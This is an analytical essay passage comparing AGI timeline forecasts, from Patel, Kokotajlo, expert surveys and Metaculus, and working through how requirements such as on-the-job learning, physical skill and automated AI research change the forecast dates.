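Forecasters rarely state how much time they allow for learning on the job or for physical skill, but their definitions of AGI often show whether they need to allow any. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort such definitions by whether a machine must do tasks or learn them, and by which tasks count. A machine could meet a "do" definition with skills it acquired before anyone used it. A "learn" definition is much closer to what the 2011 argument requires.

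In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel put even odds on 2028 for an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, as well as a competent manager could. He gave 2032 for an AI that learns on the job as easily as a person, in any white-collar work. The four-year difference is roughly the time he allowed for continual learning. In December 2025 he wrote that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years, which would be 2030 to 2035.

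Companies have been roughly quadrupling the computing power used to train their best models each year, and he thinks they will run short of chips, electricity and money for this around 2030. After that, progress would depend mainly on new ideas and the chance of success in any one year would fall, so his forecast would not move later at a steady rate as years passed without success. But if someone solves continual learning, he expects very fast progress, because copies of one model could learn thousands of different jobs and share what they learned.

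The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI companies will be able to automate their own programming. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had this happening in March 2027. The group then moved its forecasts later, and in 2026 moved them earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, defines an "automated coder" as an AI system good enough that a company with one would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

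Part of the group's case is the growth in METR's time horizons, and a simplified version shows where learning on the job comes in. Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes

$$\log_2\frac{2000}{16} \approx 7 \text{ doublings},$$

or about 28 months, which gives July 2028. But METR's times come from newcomers to a project, and maintainers can be 5 to 18 times faster. If a model has to match the maintainers, it needs another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which adds 9 to 17 months. On this calculation the missing experience costs only about a year. That holds only if the trend continues and if longer horizons can make up for a lack of learning on the job. If they can't, the curve says nothing useful about when models will replace maintainers.

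Larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%. Someone who held both median views would give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and would reach even odds only at a later date. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A single occupation that depends on months of experience could therefore delay the date, even if AI had overtaken people in all the others.

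AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts give even odds that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 round, the date was 2047. But the wording of the question affects the date more than any recent progress has. In 2023 the researchers gave 2116 when asked about automating every occupation, although a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. A 69-year difference between such similar questions means that these dates are very rough.

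| Forecast | Even-odds date | Must it learn on the job? | Does it need physical skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, taxes for a small business | 2028 | No | No |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | Mid-2028 | Only if programming requires it | No |
| Patel, any white-collar job | 2032 | Yes | No |
| AI Impacts' survey, every task | 2042 | Wherever a task requires it | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2050, if before 2100 | Wherever an occupation requires it | No |

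The latest date in the table comes from a forecast that leaves out physical skill, so physical skill can't be the main source of disagreement. The choice of forecasters and the strictness of the definition must explain much of the spread. Patel and Kokotajlo also follow AI closely for a living and chose to publish dates, so they may be better informed, more inclined to expect rapid change, or both.

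### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting site Metaculus offers a closer comparison, because it has run two questions about general AI side by side for years. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

The weaker question requires one system that can do all of the following:

- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize;
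- score at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The last one tests learning through interaction, though in a game that the learner can restart. The stronger question requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners who can send images and sound. The same system must also do well in every subject of a large exam, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and follow written instructions to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari.

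The medians are 50 months apart, and only the stronger question tests physical skill, through the model car task. If forecasters think a machine could meet the other conditions by August 2028, that task would explain the whole gap. If they expect the long Turing test to take until 2031, the task explains less than two years of the gap.

The difference between the two dates may also be an underestimate, because the weaker question's date may include time spent waiting for someone to run the tests. Nobody has held the Loebner competition since 2019, and few researchers have any reason to make a language model play Montezuma's Revenge under the required conditions. The two questions may attract different forecasters as well. Metaculus could measure how much the car condition adds by asking the same people for a third date, with all the stronger question's conditions except the car.

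Neither question requires a system to remember what it learned six months earlier, so the 50 months don't clearly allow for continual learning. Assembling a model car at a bench from instructions is also much easier than cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A machine could meet the criteria of both questions and still lack much of what sceptics in 2011 had in mind.

### The odds of getting three abilities together

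Invented numbers can show how much depends on which abilities a definition includes. Suppose the chances that machines reach human level by 2030 are 0.8 for desk tasks, 0.6 for learning on the job and 0.3 for physical skill. If the three are independent, the chance of getting all of them is

$$0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.144,$$

and the chance of the first two is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. Someone who believed all these numbers could truthfully say that human-level AI by 2030 was unlikely, or that it was nearly an even bet, depending on whether the definition included physical work.

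Independence is a strong assumption, because the same discovery could help with all three abilities. At the other extreme, a harder ability is never achieved without the easier ones. The chance of all three is then the chance of the hardest, 0.3, and the chance of the first two is 0.6.

| Definition | Independent | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Desk tasks and learning on the job | 0.48 | 0.6 |
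| Both of these and physical skill | 0.144 | 0.3 |

With these inputs, leaving out physical skill at least doubles the chance. Dependence between the requirements matters about as much for the broader definition, but much less for the narrower one. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of many requirements as if they were independent can therefore be far too sceptical.

### AI that does AI research

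The strongest reason to expect dependence is that AI research is mostly a desk task. If machines can do it, they could work on continual learning and robot control, and the gap might close soon after the first ability arrives. Hall made a version of this argument to Kruel, saying that a company with one AI as good as a human researcher could make 20,000 copies and organise them like Google.

Some evidence suggests that this has begun. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the changes that score best on automatic tests. It made one important part of the software for training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Better learning methods can also greatly reduce the amount of practice a system needs, as EfficientZero did for Atari games. If automated researchers found a similar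 improvement for robots, the time and money that physical practice takes would matter much less.

But the 23% and the 1% also show the difficulty. Speeding up one part of a process has limited value if the other parts take as long as before. If a fraction $f$ of a project consists of work that AI can speed up by a factor $s$, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

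Suppose thinking and programming take 60% of the time on a continual-learning project, and waiting for experiments takes the rest. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. For a robot project in which physical trials take 80% of the time, the limit is 1.25 times. Hall told Kruel that much of research is experimentation and data gathering, and so is limited more by resources than by intelligence. Better researchers might need fewer experiments by choosing more informative ones, which these limits don't account for, but they would still have to wait six months to test whether a robot remembers a skill for that long.

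Studies of AI's effect on ordinary programming have had mixed results. METR's 2025 trial randomly allowed or barred AI tools on 246 tasks, which 16 experienced programmers carried out in projects they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, returning participants took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. Many programmers had also become unwilling to work without AI, so those who still took part were probably the ones it helped least. The tools had clearly improved, but the study couldn't measure by how much. It also tested people working with AI assistants, which is very different from AI doing research without people.

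Kruel's respondents already disagreed about whether a human-level machine would quickly make itself vastly superhuman. Nilsson put the chance of this happening within five years at 90%, and Littman put it at 1%. Demski put it very near zero if the machine stayed on its original hardware and at 90% if it could copy itself or get more computing power. His answer was about what happens after human-level AI, but the same question about computing power applies to the last steps before it.

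Automated research can be added to the three invented chances. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it works well before 2030. If it does, let the chances for desk tasks, learning on the job and physical skill be 0.95, 0.85 and 0.5. If it doesn't, let them be 0.65, 0.35 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, but the chance of all three is now

$$0.5 \times (0.95 \times 0.85 \times 0.5) + 0.5 \times (0.65 \times 0.35 \times 0.1) \approx 0.21.$$

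This is about halfway between 0.144 and 0.3. Physical skill is still the weakest area, even if automated research succeeds, because robots have to practise in real time.

### Many specialists instead of one learner

Machines might also do most work without anyone closing the gap. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that AI would probably develop as a growing collection of services, each built for a limited job, and that one of these services would develop new ones. The collection could then take on almost any task, though no single program in it was a general learner. This is the scheduler with specialist programs from the first section, except that the system can also make the specialists it lacks.

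Goldfeder and colleagues also favour specialists. Resources are limited, they argue, so a system that uses all of them on one task should beat one that divides them among many. Learning several tasks together can also make a model worse at each, if the tasks require conflicting changes to the same parameters. Their best example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which was designed to predict the shapes of proteins and did far better than earlier methods.

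They also deny that people have general intelligence. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but an ordinary computer program can easily beat him, so in their view he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind objects that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They answer that real brains never have enough of these. Both points can be true, and neither affects when a machine will be able to do what people do.

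Recent results don't consistently favour specialists. General language models overtook systems built for trivia, and in the RoboColosseum tests GPT-6 Astra did better in unfamiliar places than models made specifically for robots. There is also a statistical reason why learning many things together can help, which El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) discuss in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*. Suppose someone measures three or more unrelated quantities $x_1, \dots, x_p$, each with the same error variance $\sigma^2$. It seems best to report each measurement as it is. But multiplying them all by

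$$1 - \frac{(p-2)\,\sigma^2}{x_1^2 + \dots + x_p^2}$$

gives a lower total squared error on average, whatever the true values are. For measurements of 1, 2 and 2 with a variance of 1, the factor is $1 - 1/9 = 8/9$. This is Stein's paradox. El-Mhamdi and his colleagues reply that the result ignores the cost of computation, and that pooled data may be private or deliberately corrupted. The improvement is also in the total, so the estimate of any one quantity can get worse.

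They mainly ask which systems people ought to build. They call a system specialised if outsiders can ask it to do only a few things, however complicated it is inside. Such systems may well be easier to specify and check, which is a reason to prefer them but doesn't show that they could cover most jobs soon.

How soon that could happen depends on whether each specialist works in more than one place. Suppose there are 640 kinds of job with 50 physical tasks each, and a robot can learn a task from 100 three-minute demonstrations. Recording one set of demonstrations for every task would take 160,000 hours, or about 80 person-years, which one company could afford. But in RoboColosseum the demonstrations came from the test site, and the robots still sometimes failed. If a million workplaces each needed their own demonstrations for one kind of job, that would take 250 million hours, or about 125,000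 person-years, and some of the work would have to be repeated whenever a workplace changed.

A specialist that could adapt to each workplace would avoid this cost, but it would have to learn on site. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this. Instead of AGI, they propose aiming for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns something new. Their specialists would therefore need to learn on site, an ability Patel expects to take until the 2030s. A collection of fixed specialists could arrive much earlier for jobs that are alike everywhere, such as preparing standard tax returns.
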